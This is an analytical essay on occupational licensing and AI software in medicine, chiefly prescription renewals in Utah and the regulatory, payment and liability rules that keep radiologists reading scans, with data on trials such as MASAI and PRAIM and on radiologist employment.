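Suppose doing a job carefully costs a trained seller an extra $20 and an untrained seller an extra $60, while the resulting reputation is worth $40 to either. Only the trained seller will take care, so a licence that makes everyone train makes careful work normal. If the training costs $30 per job, prices rise by $50 to cover the training and the extra care. A customer who values careful work at $100 gains from the licence, while one who values it at $25 would have preferred the cheaper, less careful work.

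Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that licensing mainly serves the people who already hold licences, because they usually control who may join them. With fewer practitioners, prices rise and some customers go without, so the care people receive can get worse on average even if every licence holder is excellent. Friedman preferred certification, under which the state or a private body says who is qualified but customers may hire anyone. The labour economist Morris Kleiner argues that licensing often raises prices without a matching gain in quality.

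Utah's medical board fits both accounts. All eleven members who signed its letter are doctors or physician assistants, whose occupations would lose work to the software. They are also among the people best able to spot a dangerous refill. Doctronic has a financial interest too, since it sells video visits with doctors for $39 and hopes to automate much more of doctors' routine work.

### When the accuracy of software can be measured

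Shapiro's training argument changes most when software does the work. The incentive to cut corners moves from the worker to the software's maker, which decides how much to spend on testing and monitoring. Customers cannot easily observe that spending, which is a reason to inspect the company and its product. Requiring a person to train for years would do little to improve the software.

Testing a program is also cheaper per case than testing a person. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) notes, drawing on earlier economic work, that certification tends to emerge where buyers struggle to verify quality and the market is big enough to cover its fixed cost. A $1 million test adds $1 to each renewal if a program handles a million of them, but would add $200 if a doctor handles 5,000. Licensing boards rely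 on degrees and exams partly because they can't afford to observe each doctor's work in such detail, a reason that largely doesn't apply to software.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that agreement between the software and its reviewers does not by itself show that the software is safe to use alone. For example, in the study in Doctronic's proposal, which covered 500 remote urgent-care visits, the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, while their treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. In at least 18% of cases, therefore, the leading diagnoses differed but the treatment plans matched. The different diagnoses may have called for the same treatment, or the study may have defined agreement loosely.

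Rare errors are even harder to measure. If doctors found no dangerous mistake in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, because software with that rate would get through 250 cases without one about 5% of the time. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so it would fall to about 0.24% after 1,250 renewals without a dangerous mistake. A doctor's record has the same weakness, but a fault in software can affect everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients. An update may also make earlier test results obsolete.

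Friedman's objection becomes stronger, because a licence that keeps out good software restricts supply far more than one that keeps out a few extra practitioners. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. Some patients there may be choosing between software and no renewal. But being better than nothing would not justify using the same software where doctors are available, because it could still be worse than a doctor.

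Accountability remains an argument for keeping a person involved. McGurk and Khachaturov expect licensed professionals to keep some work, regardless of the economics, because the law requires a human to bear responsibility. But a company can bear financial responsibility too. Utah requires the companies in its trials to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and patients keep their right to sue. A personal licence adds the risk that the professional will lose their career, but this helps only if they can prevent the error.

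### Fewer licence holders, more output

How many people a licensed occupation keeps depends on how much work each licence holder may take responsibility for.

| Work | What AI may already do | What still needs a licence holder | What limits each licence holder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice, United States | Research, drafting, general information | Advice on a person's own case; most companies' court filings | Time to check, and the risk of penalties |
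| Audit, India | Bookkeeping and draft accounts | Certifying the accounts | Time to check, and a cap of twenty larger companies |
| Therapy, Illinois | Notes, billing, draft treatment plans | Sessions with clients; approving plans | Hours spent in sessions |
| Prescription renewals, Utah trials | Interview patients; renew listed drugs | Difficult cases, dose changes, the name on each order | The share of cases a doctor must handle or review |

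Doctronic's results suggest that prescription renewals could take only about a third as many doctors' hours as before. Its software recommends renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. If a doctor handled the other 28 and reviewed 5% to 10% of the 72, the doctor would look at about 32 to 35 cases instead of 100. This estimate assumes that each case takes as long as before.

Most of those remaining hours come from cases the software does not approve. Ending the sample reviews would spare the doctor at most another seven cases per 100. If the software could approve 90 of every 100 requests, the doctor would see 15 to 19, even with the reviews in place. Better software could therefore reduce the demand for doctors' time by more than a further change in the rules.

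Few doctors would lose their jobs over this, since renewals are a small part of their work and many areas are short of doctors. Jobs would be more at risk in an occupation that mostly handled routine cases.

Once a doctor no longer has to read each renewal, the main limit on how many they can be named on is the risk of a lawsuit rather than time. If one renewal in 10,000 led to a malpractice claim, a doctor named on 50,000 a year would face about five claims annually. Doctronic would have to pay for that risk through the doctor's fee or its own insurance, but it wouldn't need to hire a second doctor.

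## Medical imaging: the rules on who may read a scan

Utah let software renew prescriptions mainly by suspending its own rules. An American hospital that wanted software to read scans on its own would need its state's consent, as well as a device that the FDA had authorised for that purpose, a way to bill for the result, and insurance against mistakes.

A screening mammogram is an X-ray used to check for breast cancer in a woman without symptoms. A technologist takes the images, and a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, reads them and signs a report. Software can examine the same images, but the rules on devices, licences, mammography, payment and liability each give the hospital a reason to keep a doctor reading them.

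### What the FDA lets software do

The FDA authorises each medical device for a stated use. A clinician must review the results of an assistive device, while an autonomous device may issue a result without that review. Only a few AI devices are autonomous. By 2026 the agency had cleared 1,451 AI devices, 1,104 of them for radiology, according to the National Academies.

The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the rules of American federal agencies, describes four types of assistive software for reading scans.

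| Type of software | What it does | What it leaves to a clinician | What its maker must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks areas that may be abnormal | The full review and any diagnosis | Readers do better with it |
| Cancer diagnosis | Describes how suspicious a lesion looks | Decisions on diagnosis and care | Readers do better with it |
| Combined detection and diagnosis | Finds and describes fractures, lesions and other disease | A complete review of the scan | Readers do better with it |
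| Triage | Alerts clinicians to urgent scans | Every reading, since it may not remove a scan from the queue | Effective triage, such as faster review of urgent scans |

None of the four may report a mammogram alone. Triage software can put the most urgent scans first, but it doesn't reduce the number the radiologist has to read.

According to Works in Progress, makers of assistive tools only have to match products already on the market. The regulations require somewhat more. For three of the four types, makers must provide evidence that people read scans better with the software than without it. Makers must also test the software by itself, but the regulations focus mainly on whether it helps the person using it.

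The FDA controls which uses a company may sell a device for, and generally leaves the practice of medicine to the states. A radiologist who glanced at the software's result for two seconds and signed the report might be committing malpractice, but the device rules set no minimum review time and no limit on how many scans one doctor may review, so they work like a sign-off rule.

### Why autonomous devices need more evidence

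When a doctor and a program both read a scan, a disease goes unnoticed only if both miss it. If each misses 13% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss about 1.7%. But their mistakes are often related, because faint disease is hard for both to detect, and a doctor who trusts the software may look less carefully where it has found nothing. At worst, the doctor always follows the software and together they miss 13%, the same share as an autonomous device that nobody checks.

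Works in Progress says the bar is higher because a single software fault can harm many patients. It adds that the maker of an autonomous tool must show that the tool will reject a scan that is blurry or comes from an unfamiliar scanner.

The rules for software that examines the retina, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Diagnostic Devices*, show what the extra evidence involves. The maker must test the software under the conditions clinics will use it in, and measure how much its results vary with the camera and its operator. It must also train operators to take good images and test whether the training works. No specialist is there to notice a bad photograph, so the device's safety depends partly on the quality of the images.

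Works in Progress reports that a company must obtain new regulatory approval whenever it retrains the model behind its software, but the FDA has begun to relax this requirement. A June 2026 regulation on software that takes measurements from images provides for a plan that sets out future changes and how the maker will test them. Changes within an authorised plan don't each need a new application.

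In 2020 two radiologists' organisations, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America, asked the FDA to wait before creating a route to autonomous reading (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They objected even to software that only identifies normal scans, arguing that nobody had established how to make sure it would work at different hospitals. RAPS (2020), an association of regulatory specialists, reported that they also wanted long-term monitoring, and a doctor's oversight of each use of software that keeps learning after its release.

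Their members stood to lose work to such software, but the concern about different hospitals was reasonable. According to Works in Progress, 38% of the AI models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites had been tested on data from only one hospital.

### IDx-DR, an eye test without an eye specialist

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system for diagnosis it had allowed in any field of medicine. The system checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness.

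Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes with a specified camera and send the images to a server. Software analyzes the images, and no eye specialist looks at them. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient should repeat the test in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have never had a diagnosis of retinopathy. The images must measure at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare, small pupils or poor focus spoil them, the software must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. The software's labelling must warn that it screens for only one disease, so a clear result does not mean that the eyes are healthy.

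In a trial of about 900 adults with diabetes, 96.1% had images that the software could use. It detected 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 89.5% of those without it, according to a copy of the FDA file published by Innolitics, a consultancy.

If 200 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, and all the images were usable, the results would be:

| | Referred to a specialist | Told to return in 12 months |
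|---|---|---|
| 200 patients with the disease | 175 | 25 |
| 800 patients without it | 84 | 716 |
| All 1,000 patients | 259 | 741 |

Specialists would examine about a quarter of the 1,000 patients instead of all of them, and about 3% of those whom the software cleared would have the disease. But that reduction assumes that all 1,000 would otherwise have seen a specialist. If many would have skipped the examination, the software could find new patients and give specialists more work.

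IDx-DR also made it easier for competitors to reach the market. In November 2022 the FDA cleared AEYE-DS through the usual procedure for devices that resemble an existing one. It has the same patient restrictions as IDx-DR, according to Innolitics (2022), and in a study of 531 people it detected 93% of cases and correctly ruled out the disease in 91% of those without it. Radiologists lost little or no work to either product, since eye specialists normally read retinal photographs.

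### Who may interpret a mammogram

Even if the FDA authorised similar software for mammograms, an American hospital would still need its state to accept the software's report. State licensing laws allow only doctors and certain other professionals to make a diagnosis. Retinal software fits within those laws fairly easily because a licensed clinician orders the test and acts on the result. The result of a mammogram is the radiologist's report, so software that issued the report would be doing work that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

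Mammography also has federal standards for its staff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards*, a doctor who interprets mammograms must:

- hold a state medical licence
- have a recognised specialist certificate or at least three months of formal training in mammography
- complete 60 hours of education in the subject
- interpret 240 mammograms under supervision in the six months before starting to work alone
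- interpret at least 960 in every 24 months after an initial period

These standards describe a person's career, and they offer software no way to qualify. Changing state law would not remove them.

The minimum of 960 works out to about two mammograms per working day, which most specialists easily exceed. There is no maximum, so a doctor may read as many as they have time to read carefully.

If software began to clear normal mammograms, the minimum could reduce the number of doctors who read the rest. A region that produces 48,000 mammograms a year can keep at most 100 doctors qualified if one doctor reads each image. If software cleared 60% of them, the remaining 19,200 would be enough for only 40 doctors. A doctor who fell below the minimum would have to read up to 240 mammograms under supervision before working alone again. Small clinics would be affected first, and might send their scans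 to larger centres.

### What insurers pay for

American insurers generally pay for medical services by code, and the usual imaging codes are written for scans that a doctor interprets. A payment rule like this can protect a job as effectively as a ban on automating it. Suppose an insurer pays $40 for each reading, the radiologist's time costs the hospital $30, and software would cost $5. The hospital earns $10 if the radiologist reads the scan, but loses $5 if software reads it alone, because the insurer pays nothing for that reading.

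If the insurer paid the same fee for a reading by software, the hospital would earn $35 a scan and have a strong reason to switch. A health service with a fixed budget doesn't depend on fees, so it would save $25 a scan as soon as the law allowed software to read scans alone.

West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, argues that American law prohibits providers from billing for AI radiologists. To check the rules, West asked a language model to pick ten AI imaging products at random and then verified the details by hand. Patients could not legally use any of the ten on their own. Only one had a billing code, and a provider could use that code only if a person also did some of the work.

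Ten products are too few to describe the market. Even if a quarter of all products were legal for patients to use, a random sample of ten would contain none of them about 6% of the time. At least two of West's ten don't read scans, since one guides people performing ultrasounds and another improves image quality. A commenter on the post also objected that the likely buyers were hospitals rather than patients. West agreed that the important question is whether the user has a licence.

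Since 2021, the United States has had a billing code for retinal images that software analyses and reports by itself, so a clinic can charge for a test like IDx-DR without a doctor's reading. This exception shows that payment rules can change once an autonomous device exists, but a maker must first spend money on the device without knowing whether insurers will pay for it.

In 2026 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay extra for an AI product that alerts doctors to urgent problems on CT scans of the body. Aidoc, an imaging software company, makes the product. Medicare pays at most $137.53 a case, which is 65% of the average cost, according to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* (2026). The average cost must therefore be about $212, so the hospital has to cover at least $74 of it. The payments began on 1 October and cover eligible hospital inpatients for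 up to three years, as Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026) reported.

This money doesn't help a hospital replace its radiologists, because the software only triages scans. A doctor still has to read every scan, and Medicare pays for the software on top of the reading. Such payments may be harder to get for later products. Aidoc's software qualified through an easier route for devices that the FDA had designated as breakthroughs, and Medicare is closing that route to applications for the 2028 fiscal year onward. Applicants will then have to show that their devices substantially improve on existing technology.

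### Who pays for a mistake

Even if a hospital could bill for a scan read by software, it would still need insurance against the software's mistakes. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and patients often sue radiologists. Works in Progress reports that insurers now commonly limit cover to readings "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician" and exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. The insurer Berkley calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

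Insurers have a reason for this even if software makes no more mistakes than doctors do. Suppose 100 hospitals each employ one radiologist, who has an independent 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million claim. The insurer pays $1 million a year on average, and will pay more than $5 million less than once in 1,000 years. If the hospitals all use one program instead, with a 1% chance a year of a fault that causes a $1 million claim at every hospital, the average is still $1 million, but the insurer faces a $100 million bill about once a century. It would have to hold far more money in reserve, and might prefer not to offer the cover.

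It is unclear how many malpractice policies exclude AI radiology. West's post first says that malpractice insurance does not cover it, but a footnote refers only to "some insurers". A hospital system large enough to insure itself could also accept the risk without an insurer's approval.

The maker can take on the risk instead. Digital Diagnostics, which sells IDx-DR, carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse a clinic for damages caused by the software's errors, but only if the clinic has followed the FDA label exactly. If staff tested someone who had already been diagnosed with retinopathy, the clinic could have to pay the claim itself. This promise is easier to make for a program that checks for one disease and gives one of two results than for one that reads body scans, where it might miss hundreds of different conditions.

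When insurers refuse to cover software used without supervision, a doctor's signature becomes valuable, however little the doctor adds to the reading. If the software costs $5 a scan, a hospital would gain by paying a doctor to check the result quickly and sign it. The doctor would still have to answer for any mistake, so they would have a reason to spend longer on the check than the hospital might like.

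### Software that drafts the report

A program can save a radiologist time even if it doesn't work alone. Aidoc's First Read, for example, analyses chest X-rays and drafts text for the report. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had designated First Read a breakthrough device, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

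A breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and a faster review. The company still needs a separate decision before it can sell the product for that use, and the designation does not allow a hospital to send a patient a report that no doctor has checked. IDx-DR received the same designation about two months before its authorisation, but the FDA can also refuse a device it has designated.

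First Read could still greatly reduce radiologists' hours if the FDA authorises it as a drafting tool. A radiologist who takes three minutes to read a chest X-ray and dictate a report can finish 20 an hour. If checking a draft took two minutes, the same person could finish 30, and two radiologists could do the work of three. None of the rules described above would prevent this, since a licensed doctor would still review each scan and sign the report.

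How much time a software-drafted report saves depends on how carefully the radiologist checks it. A radiologist who examines the whole image before reading the draft saves only the time spent dictating. Reading the draft first may be faster, but it makes the radiologist more likely to miss what the software missed.

### Europe's first unread mammograms

European regulators have gone further than the FDA. On 2 September 2026, Vara, a Berlin company, announced a European certificate for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it (Vara, 2026). The company calls it the world's first such certificate for breast imaging.

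The certificate lets Vara sell the system for organised screening programmes, which invite women without symptoms for regular checks. It does not cover women who have found a lump or need further tests. The software may report only the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read each of the others.

European programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% turn out to be normal, according to Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff. These programmes can replace one of the two readers with software and still have a doctor look at every image. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they can't cut back gradually in this way. Vara already had a certificate for its software to act as an independent second reader.

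The saving from each arrangement depends on how many mammograms the software clears. If it cleared 600 out of 1,000, radiologists would have this much to read:

| Arrangement | Radiologists' readings per 1,000 mammograms |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists read each one | 2,000 |
| One radiologist and the software read each one | 1,000 |
| Software clears 600; two radiologists read the rest | 800 |
| Software clears 600; one radiologist reads the rest | 400 |

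Using software as the second reader halves radiologists' reading work while a radiologist still reads every mammogram. Letting the software clear normal mammograms, with two radiologists reading the rest, would save only another 200 readings.

Vara's main evidence is PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Radiologists who used the software found significantly more cancers than those who did not, and had less work. The study followed ordinary screening and excluded nobody, so its results are more likely to hold in practice than those of a laboratory test. But Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that PRAIM tested a different way of using the software.

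The difference matters because radiologists in the study remained responsible for the readings. A screening programme most needs to know how many cancers would be among the mammograms that nobody reads. A higher overall detection rate does not show this, because the software could help radiologists find more cancers on suspicious images and still miss a few on images it classifies as normal.

Vara relies on a monitoring system to catch such problems. It tracks changes in equipment, the number of cancers found and the number of women called back for tests. If the figures move outside set limits, the system returns the clinic to full reading by radiologists. This meets part of what the American radiology societies asked for in 2020. However, a rise in missed cancers can take time to show up, because a woman whose cancer the software missed may have no symptoms for months or years.

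The fallback also requires spare radiologists. In the example above, a clinic that had cut its readings to 400 per 1,000 mammograms would suddenly need to do 2,000. If it had reduced its staff to match, it would face a long backlog, so a careful programme would keep more radiologists than its daily work required or arrange to borrow them.

The certificate does not override national screening rules, so any country that requires two human readers still does. Germany, where Vara's software is most widely used, built its programme on independent readings by two doctors. Vara said in its announcement that any rollout depends on national guidelines. Muff acknowledges that some of these do not yet allow mammograms to go unread by a human, and that programmes will not adopt the system "tomorrow". He argues that guideline writers had nothing to consider until a certified product existed, so the certificate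 may begin to change the guidelines.

### A hospital chief's challenge to the rules

Mitchell Katz, the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a forum on 25 March 2026 that regulation keeps many radiologists in their current work. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he said, if hospitals were ready to take on the "regulatory challenge". Radiology Business reported his remarks in *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*.

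Katz wants software to read mammograms and X-rays first, and radiologists to check only those it flags as abnormal. He asked other hospital chiefs why they should not press New York State to allow this. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said it would be a "game-changer".

Changing the state's rules would not be enough for mammograms. Katz's hospitals would also need software the FDA had authorised to work alone, a change to the federal standards for interpreting mammograms, and insurers willing to pay. The plan closely resembles what Vara's system does, but Vara's European certificate would not count in New York.

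David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital network, supported Katz. He said that for women who are not at high risk, a negative result from the software his hospitals use is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That rate is low partly because few of the women screened have cancer. If 50 of every 10,000 had it, a program that called every mammogram normal would be wrong only 50 times in 10,000. Missing 3 of those 50 cancers would be a good result, but whether it is better than a radiologist's depends on how many cancers radiologists miss among the same women.

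Radiologists' replies ranged from alarm to mild optimism. Mohammed Suhail, in San Diego, told Radiology Business that letting AI read scans alone would immediately harm and kill patients. In an interview for *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026), Nick Galante said he expects the software to leave more time for difficult cases and for talking to patients. Andrew Del Gaizo, who also works for an AI company, expects radiologists' role to change rather than disappear.

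Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School compared the software to an airliner's autopilot. He said he would still choose a plane with two pilots, even knowing the data. Many patients may feel the same way about a scan, but their preference for a human backup doesn't show that the backup prevents harm.

Both sides have money at stake, since Katz pays radiologists' salaries and his critics earn them. Suhail said hospitals would happily cut costs at patients' expense "as long as it's legal". He and Katz both think the law keeps hospitals from cutting costs, but they disagree about whether it should.

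## How much of radiologists' continued employment the rules explain

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists than it did in 2016. In 2025 Hinton clarified that he had meant only image analysis.

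Even if Hinton was right about how well software would read some scans, his advice to young doctors could still have been bad. The rules on devices, licences, payment and liability might have kept radiologists in work, but so might their other duties or a growing number of scans. The software may also not have been good enough for many years.

### Jobs, training places and pay

The number of practising radiologists in the United States rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022, from 34,328 to 38,306, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The population grew nearly as fast, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology reports a 17.3% increase in radiologists between 2014 and 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations,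 according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

Hospitals have also expanded training, offering 1,478 places in diagnostic and interventional radiology in 2026, 5% more than the year before (Radiology Business, *Match Day 2026*, 2026). (Interventional radiologists use imaging to guide procedures inside the body.) About 35 of these places went unfilled, compared with one in 2022 (AuntMinnie, 2026). APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, found that applicants for diagnostic radiology had fallen 15.5% from their 2023 peak. Fear of AI may have put some applicants off. But there are still about five applicants for every three places, and in the latest year total applicants across all specialties fell faster than applicants to radiology.

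Pay is a better guide to demand than the number of radiologists. Training places limit the supply, so a fall in demand would probably reduce radiologists' pay before it reduced their numbers, as West points out. Their average pay rose 6.6% in 2025, to $609,684, while doctors' pay overall rose 2%, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. Another survey found an average of $571,000 and a rise of about 9%, but only about 177 radiologists answered it (Stempniak, in *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*). Works in Progress reports that pay rose 48% in the decade to 2025, but prices rose by about a third, so the real gain was roughly a tenth.

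Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Those long-open jobs equal about 4% of the number of radiologists in the country. Because most of the jobs are in certain states, Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) described the shortage as "smaller and more local than believed".

### Early software that found no more cancers

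For much of this period, software was too weak to replace radiologists. In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. From 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of American mammograms.

Works in Progress describes a study of 430,000 screening mammograms taken from 200,000 women between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Other research found that the software led doctors to call 10% more women back for tests without finding more cancers. A second human reader, by contrast, found more cancers and slightly reduced the number of women called back. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

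Part of the problem was how doctors responded to the software. In a 2004 experiment, 20 breast specialists who saw its prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, which suggests that doctors took the lack of a prompt to mean there was no cancer. Laboratory tests can be a poor guide to how doctors behave in practice. A study of 27 mammogram readers found no meaningful link between their accuracy on a set of test images and their accuracy on real patients.

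In 2005, repealing every US rule on who may read a mammogram would have put hardly any radiologists out of work, because no hospital had software it could trust to work alone. The payment rule of the time even encouraged doctors to use software, although the software did not help them.

Payment still strongly influences which products spread. Software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries rose from 1.90% of the relevant CT claims in late 2025 to 7.09% in the second quarter of 2026, after insurers agreed to cover it and it gained a permanent billing code. The figures come from MedScout, a market-data company, in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). Wide use in hospitals is therefore weak evidence that a program is good.

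### What newer trials changed

Modern software has done much better in screening. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of software that scored each mammogram for risk. With the software, one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores. This cut readings by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0.

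A higher detection rate can be misleading, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's final results, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026, therefore include a count of cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the group with software and 1.76 in the group without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With the software, radiologists did little more than half the usual reading, and there was no sign that they missed more cancers.

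At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, as in Germany's PRAIM study. ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, comes closer to testing software on its own. Two radiologists and the software each assessed every mammogram. The software alone picked out 246 of the cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists together. But radiologists discussed the suspicious cases before calling anyone back, so the study did not test software that makes the final decision.

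The old finding that software detects no more cancers therefore no longer holds for screening. In 2025, Works in Progress wrote that each question about a scan needed its own model, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them. This is now less of a problem, because Aidoc's software for CT scans of the body uses one large model to look for a range of urgent problems. A program's accuracy may still fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans it was not trained on.

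These advances have saved most hospitals little time so far. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down, because they must work out which findings are real. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which covers every radiology department in Britain's National Health Service, 58% of departments used AI to help interpret images. Of these, 13% said it had reduced their workload and 15% said it had increased it. Software that drafts reports reduced the workload in 24% of the departments using it, a better result, but only 11% of all departments had it.

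But this experience is weak evidence of what would happen without the rules. A doctor who must read the whole scan anyway loses time by also checking the software's findings, unless the software speeds up another part of the work. The census measured software in the role the rules allow, and the same program might save far more time if it could clear scans on its own.

### How much of the job is reading scans

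Radiologists also supervise examinations, advise other doctors and teach. Works in Progress cites a study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If that is typical, radiologists would still have most of their current work even if software interpreted every image.

One reader of the article objected that the 64% of time not spent reading scans includes meals and personal time, as well as teaching and interventional procedures, which many radiologists don't do. Conversations with colleagues account for only 17.8% of the total. A radiologist who only read scans and talked to colleagues, in the same proportions, would spend 67% of the time reading.

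A newer and broader figure falls in between. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that British consultants, the most senior grade of radiologist, spend 48% of their time reporting on scans, including 17% spent reporting with trainees. They spend another 16% discussing patients in meetings with other specialists.

| Time counted | Share spent reading scans | Radiologists needed, out of 100, if software did all the reading |
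|---|---|---|
| Whole day, including meals (three hospitals, 2012) | 36% | 64 |
| British consultants' working time (2025) | 48% | 52 |
| Only reading and talking to colleagues (three hospitals, 2012) | 67% | 33 |

The last column assumes that the number of scans and the time spent on other duties stay the same. Under any of these figures, the other duties would save many jobs but not all of them, so they cannot explain why radiology has kept growing.

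Radiologists' duties other than reading scans are an even weaker explanation for the continued employment of those who mainly read scans. In Britain, 654 consultants now do most of their work for teleradiology companies, which report on scans remotely. That is more than twice as many as five years ago, even though these jobs include few of the other duties that are supposed to protect radiologists.

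### More scans, and someone to read them

Radiologists have become much more productive before without losing their jobs. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. Within a year of the change, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital were 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. For patients sent home from emergency departments, the typical wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors ordered scans more freely, and the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Works in Progress reports that no radiologists were laid off.

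The figures do not prove that faster reading always creates more work than it saves. A 60% increase in scans would have required about 26% more of radiologists' time if they had all become 27% more productive, but 19% less if they had all become 98% more productive. The comparison is also limited because the productivity figures come from one Canadian hospital and the scan volumes from the United States, where faster scanners and other changes added to demand.

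Demand is still rising quickly. In Britain, complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by an average of 5.9% a year from 2020 to 2025, while the consultant workforce grew by 3.9% a year. Radiologists would have to get about 2% faster every year to keep up.

The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that Britain has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. The existing workforce could close that gap only if software cut the time spent reporting scans by about two-thirds, assuming its other duties grew in step with the number of scans. The college has an interest in a high estimate because it campaigns for more training places, and it also believes that doctors order many unnecessary scans. Even so, the British figures make it hard to attribute demand for radiologists mainly to American billing rules, which don't apply in Britain. In 2025, 38% of British departments had a recruitment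 freeze because hospitals lacked the money to hire more radiologists, even though they had enough work for them.

However, more scans create work for radiologists only if a radiologist has to read each one. When hospitals went digital, a doctor still read every image. If software could read scans alone and the law allowed it, growth in imaging would create jobs mainly for the technologists who take the images. The San Francisco Bay Area already has about 600 fewer of them than would be normal for a labour market of its size, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026). Rising demand and legal protection are therefore not fully separate explanations, because the amount of radiologists' time each scan requires depends partly on the rules.

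### Mousa and West on the role of the law

Legal and insurance hurdles are only one of three reasons Deena Mousa gives in the Works in Progress article for radiologists' continued employment. The other two are the software's weak performance in hospitals and the other parts of a radiologist's job. Mousa thinks many other skilled occupations resemble radiology because they combine varied tasks, high stakes and demand that grows when the work gets cheaper. She expects AI to create more human work in these jobs at first.

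West believes that Mousa understates the legal barriers. A worker has good job security, however capable the machine is, if customers may not hire anyone else, insurers will not pay for a replacement, and anyone who tries one is likely to be sued. Few other workers have all these protections, so West thinks radiology is a poor guide to their future. West also regards Hinton's prediction as an offhand remark and does not think its failure is a reason to dismiss careful forecasts of falling wages.

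The disagreement depends partly on why the legal barriers exist. A commenter on West's post suggested that using AI without a radiologist may be illegal because the software doesn't work well enough. In that case, the law would reflect the software's quality and would change as it improved. West agreed that the software is probably not more clearly safe than eyeglasses, but pointed out that this is a demanding standard, since Americans need an optometrist's exam before they can buy prescription glasses. A rule that strict could block software that is already as good as a doctor.

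Mousa's account fits most of the past decade better. Until recently, hospitals had little software they could trust to work alone, so the law had little automation to prevent. West's argument has grown stronger as the software has improved, and it is convincing about other occupations. Mousa gives content moderation as an example of a different kind of industry, where machines make 94% of decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. No licensed professional has to sign those decisions, but a wrongly deleted post also does far less harm than a missed cancer. We can't tell from this comparison which of those two differences matters more.

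### If the rules on normal mammograms disappeared

If the United States let software clear normal screening mammograms, paid hospitals for the results and made it possible to insure against mistakes, some hospitals would certainly try it. The Swedish trials make Mitchell Katz's plan for his New York hospitals look reasonable.

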